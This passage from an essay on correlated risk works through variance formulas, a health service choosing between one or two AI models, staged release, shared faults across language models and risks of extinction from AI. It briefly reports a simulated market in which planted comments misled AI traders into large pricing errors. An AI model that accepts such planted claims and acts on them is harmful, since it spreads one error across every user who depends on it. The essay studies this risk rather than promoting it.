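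Bernard and colleagues compare navigation with banking. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) studies banks that lower their own risk of failure by diversifying their investments. If many banks diversify in similar ways, they become more likely to fail together. Harvard's *A plan for better banking* (2011) describes the resulting dilemma for regulators, who may make the whole system more dangerous by making each bank safer. Hospitals that all switch to the most accurate diagnostic model are in a similar position, because each makes fewer mistakes than before but they all make the same ones.

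### How correlation adds up

Suppose each of N users has the same risk p of a harmful failure, and each pair of users has the same correlation ρ. Each user contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of failures, and each pair contributes 2ρp(1 − p). Since there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, the variance is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

With 1,000 users and a 1 per cent risk, the expected number of failures is 10. The standard deviation is about 3 if the failures are independent and about 32 if their correlation, ρ, is 0.1. At that correlation, learning that one user has had a failure raises another's risk from 1 per cent to about 11 per cent.

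Because the formula multiplies ρ by N − 1, a correlation too small to notice between two people can matter a lot in a large population. A correlation of 0.001 raises the standard deviation only from 3.1 to 4.4 for 1,000 users, but from about 100 to about 3,150 for a million.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use the same relationship for averages. Dividing the formula by N² gives the variance of the proportion of users who have a failure:

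(1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/N + ρp(1 − p).

The first term shrinks as the number of users grows, but the second doesn't. Ross and colleagues call the second term a floor. With a risk of 1 per cent and a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the proportion can't fall below about 3.1 percentage points, however many people use the system.

As with the earlier group of a hundred people, very different dangers can produce the same risk and correlation. Here, one possibility is a 9 per cent chance of a faulty update that harms about 110 people. Another is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 1,000 have a failure, with each facing an independent risk of 0.9 per cent otherwise.

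### One model or two for 1,000 users

Suppose a health service wants 1,000 patients to rely on AI for treatment advice. It could give them all one model with a 2 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that kills everyone who uses it. Or it could give 500 patients a model with a 1 per cent chance of such a flaw and the other 500 a model with a 3 per cent chance, with the two flaws independent of each other.

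| | One model | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that nobody dies | 98% | 96.03% |
| Chance that 500 die | 0 | 3.94% |
| Chance that all 1,000 die | 2% | 0.03% |

Using two models makes the death of all 1,000 patients far less likely, but it raises the chance of any deaths from 2 to 3.97 per cent.

If the service assigns the models by district, half the patients have a 1 per cent risk and half a 3 per cent risk. If it draws lots instead, everyone has a 2 per cent risk before the draw, and the distribution of deaths stays the same.

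The case for a lottery is stronger here than in hiring. Hedden and Raghavan discuss Broome's view that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it. They doubt that this counts against a shared hiring algorithm, since some applicants are better qualified than others. But patients with the same illness seem to have equal claims to the safer model. If some patients need accurate advice much more than others, the service might reasonably give them the safer model without a lottery.

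If the flaws are permanent, the service should draw lots only once, because patients who switched models every week would all soon have used both. Everyone's risk would then be 3.97 per cent, and expected deaths would nearly double to about 40. Switching is better suited to temporary failures such as outages, because each patient depends on only one model at a time.

The main theories rank the three arrangements as follows.

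| Theory or aim | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Fewest expected deaths | All equal |
| Ex post prioritarianism | All equal |
| Concave function of deaths, such as −d² | Two models above one, however assigned |
| Bommier and Zuber, with a positive ε | Two models above one, however assigned |
| Convex function of deaths, such as −√d | One model above two, however assigned |
| Fleurbaey's criterion | One model above two, however assigned |
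| Ex ante prioritarianism | One model equal to two by lot, both above two by district |
| Equal chances and catastrophe aversion together | Two by lot first; the rest depends on the weights |

A planner with both of Keeney's aims therefore clearly prefers to use two models and assign them to patients by lot. Fleurbaey's planner prefers one model because using two creates a 3.94 per cent chance that half the patients die while the other half live.

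The ex ante prioritarian only very slightly prefers the lottery to assignment by district. If the concave function is the square root, equalising the risks is worth only about a fortieth of an expected death, because survival chances of 97 and 99 per cent are nearly the same.

Safety rules could also require the lottery. Suppose a regulator uses an FN line with slope 2 that allows a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths, and therefore a 4 per cent chance of 500 or more. The single model fails this test, but the two models narrowly pass. If the regulator also caps individual risk at 2 per cent, the models must be assigned by lot.

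### If the second model is worse

An obvious alternative is to give everyone the model with the 1 per cent risk, which would halve expected deaths to 10. The table compares this option with two ways of dividing the patients.

| Patients on the 1% and 3% models | Expected deaths | Chance that all 1,000 die | Average of d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 0 | 10 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 750 and 250 | 15 | 0.03% | 7,613 |
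| 500 and 500 | 20 | 0.03% | 10,150 |

Even the strongly catastrophe-averse planner with −d² would rather give everyone the better model than divide the patients equally, because an equal division is worthwhile only if the second model's risk is less than about 2.9 times the first's. With the milder function −d^1.5, the limit is about 1.8 times. A planner who is neutral about catastrophe would never use a worse model to spread the risk.

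The planner with −d² finds an unequal division more attractive. Giving the weaker model to a quarter of the patients protects against losing everyone just as well as an equal division does, and causes five fewer expected deaths. But it causes five more than giving everyone the better model. As the previous sections explained, those extra expected deaths are hard to justify unless losing all the patients at once would do additional damage.

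Dividing the patients equally makes more sense if the better model can serve only 500 people, or if nobody knows which model is better. The service may not find out quickly. If a flaw affects all of a model's users at once, a thousand users provide no more evidence than one about how often such flaws occur. If each model has a fixed chance of a mass failure each year, a model with a 1 per cent chance would go 50 years without one 61 per cent of the time, and a model with a 3 per cent chance would do so 22 per cent of the time. Fifty years without a mass failure would therefore be only moderate evidence that a model was the safer one.

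People and companies usually choose their own models. Someone who can choose between a 1 per cent risk and a 3 per cent risk has no personal reason to take the larger one for the sake of diversity. Ross and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, much like the one facing firms that adopt the same hiring algorithm.

A second model may be more useful as a backup than as the main model for some of the users. If users can tell when the first model has failed and switch in time, they come to harm only when both fail. With independent risks of 1 and 3 per cent, everyone's risk is 0.03 per cent and expected deaths are 0.3, so every planner who wants fewer deaths should prefer the backup. A backup works well for outages but not for wrong answers that look right.

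Developers could also combine the models' judgements. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations, firms that shared a ranking based on the average of all their estimates chose better candidates than firms that each used their own estimates. Firms that shared a single estimate did worst. But Hedden and Raghavan note that collecting the data and building the models may be too expensive. Users would also all rely on the same combined system, so they would share any errors that remain.

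### If the models share faults

The chance of losing everyone is 0.03 per cent if the two models' flaws are independent. If half of the better model's 1 per cent risk instead comes from a fault that both models share, and each model's total risk stays the same, the chance that all 1,000 patients die is about 0.51 per cent, or 17 times as high.

In the worst case, the weaker model is flawed whenever the better one is, so the chance of losing everyone is 1 per cent, half the chance with the original single model. But using both models has no advantage over giving everyone the better one, because the chance of losing everyone is the same and there is an additional 2 per cent chance that 500 people die.

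If the service doesn't know how the models' flaws are related, it can say only that the chance of losing everyone is between zero and 1 per cent. Assigning the models by lot doesn't widen this range. More equal risks do widen the range in the theorem by Blanchet and colleagues, but that theorem is about a planner who knows nothing about how people's risks are related. The service knows that patients with the same model share its flaws.

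Shared faults are a realistic worry, since different language models often give the same wrong answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, even models that seem independent may have the same weaknesses because they process information in similar ways.

Ross and colleagues tested seven language models on 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then measured how similar the rest was across models. More capable models behaved more alike, but coming from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging any number of models could reduce the variance of this behaviour by only about half. The behaviour isn't always a mistake, so these figures can't be used directly as correlations between accidents.

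In a simulated market, a common source of information also caused errors. When the information was accurate, adding AI traders brought the price closer to the asset's true value. In another test, every AI trader saw eight comments in each round claiming that the reported value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With these comments, a market made up entirely of AI traders had pricing errors five to seven times as large as a market of random traders. Each simulation used only one AI model, so the results don't show how a mixture would have behaved. But two different medical models could plausibly make the same mistake if both relied on the same faulty drug database.

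### Releasing a model in stages

A planner can also limit mass failures by giving a new model to a small group first. Suppose the health service gives the single model with the 2 per cent risk to 50 patients and waits. If the service always discovers a fatal flaw at this stage, expected deaths fall from 20 to 1, and at most 50 people can die.

The risks are now unequal, because the first 50 patients still have a 2 per cent risk while the other 950 have none. But compared with immediate release, 950 people have a lower risk and nobody has a higher one, so an ex ante prioritarian would approve. A planner who looked only at the gap between people's risks would object, which is a reason not to use that measure alone. If the service chose the first group by lot, everyone's risk would be 0.1 per cent before the draw.

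The benefit depends on detecting the flaw in time. If the service detects it only 80 per cent of the time, the later patients have a 0.4 per cent risk and expected deaths are 4.8. This is still far better than releasing the model to everyone at once.

Early users may accept the extra risk if they get the benefits sooner, but other people may be exposed without choosing to be. Baidu's taxis returned to Wuhan in August 2026 after about four months away, and Ifeng reported that people could book them in three districts. Pedestrians and other drivers in those districts would be the first to encounter any remaining fault.

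Staged release would not catch the kind of bug that Bernard and colleagues imagine. If the navigation system works perfectly until a particular date, early users will have no trouble, and every car may have the system by the time the bug appears.

### A risk that everyone dies

The extreme case is an AI system that might kill the whole population. Everyone then faces the same individual risk, and the deaths are perfectly correlated because either everyone dies or nobody does. A concern for equality, whether of chances or of outcomes, therefore gives no reason to object to such a risk.

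Concern for equality can count against saving only some of the people at risk. Suppose a shelter would remove Bob's risk but leave Ann's unchanged. Their chances of dying and their possible outcomes would become unequal. Under Sarin's formula, a planner rejects the shelter if the combined weight on equal outcomes and equal chances is more than three quarters of the weight on deaths. Drawing lots for the place in the shelter would make their chances equal, but one might still die while the other lived.

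The objection to a risk of killing everyone must therefore have another basis. As with the particle collider, even a tiny chance can mean many expected deaths, and a planner may also count the loss of future generations or be averse to losing something irreplaceable. People might also object that the developers chose the risk and would receive much of the benefit, while everyone else had to bear it without being asked. This objection concerns consent and the distribution of benefits, so it applies even when the risks are equal.

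Using several models can make a catastrophe more likely when a flaw in any one of them could kill everyone. In the health service example, a flaw harms only the people who use that model. If a flaw in either model killed everyone instead, the chance that everyone dies would be the 3.97 per cent chance of at least one flaw, almost twice the 2 per cent chance with a single model.

All these comparisons use known probabilities, but there is no agreed probability that AI will cause human extinction. Stefánsson argues that we can't reliably say whether extinction is more or less likely than other outcomes. Experts may offer numbers, but he thinks they would readily admit that these are guesses. This makes expected utility theory difficult to apply. The theory implies that some chance of extinction is small enough to accept in return for a 0.1 per cent increase in global GDP, but a planner who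 doesn't know the chance can't tell whether a particular project's risk is that small.

Stefánsson mentions three other approaches: choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, waiting for more information, and choosing an option that can be changed later. The first gives no guidance if everyone might also die without the AI system, for example in a pandemic that it could have prevented. Waiting helps only if useful evidence arrives before the harm occurs. With a medical model, people could learn of the danger after a few early users die, but they would have no such warning with a system whose first serious failure kills everyone.
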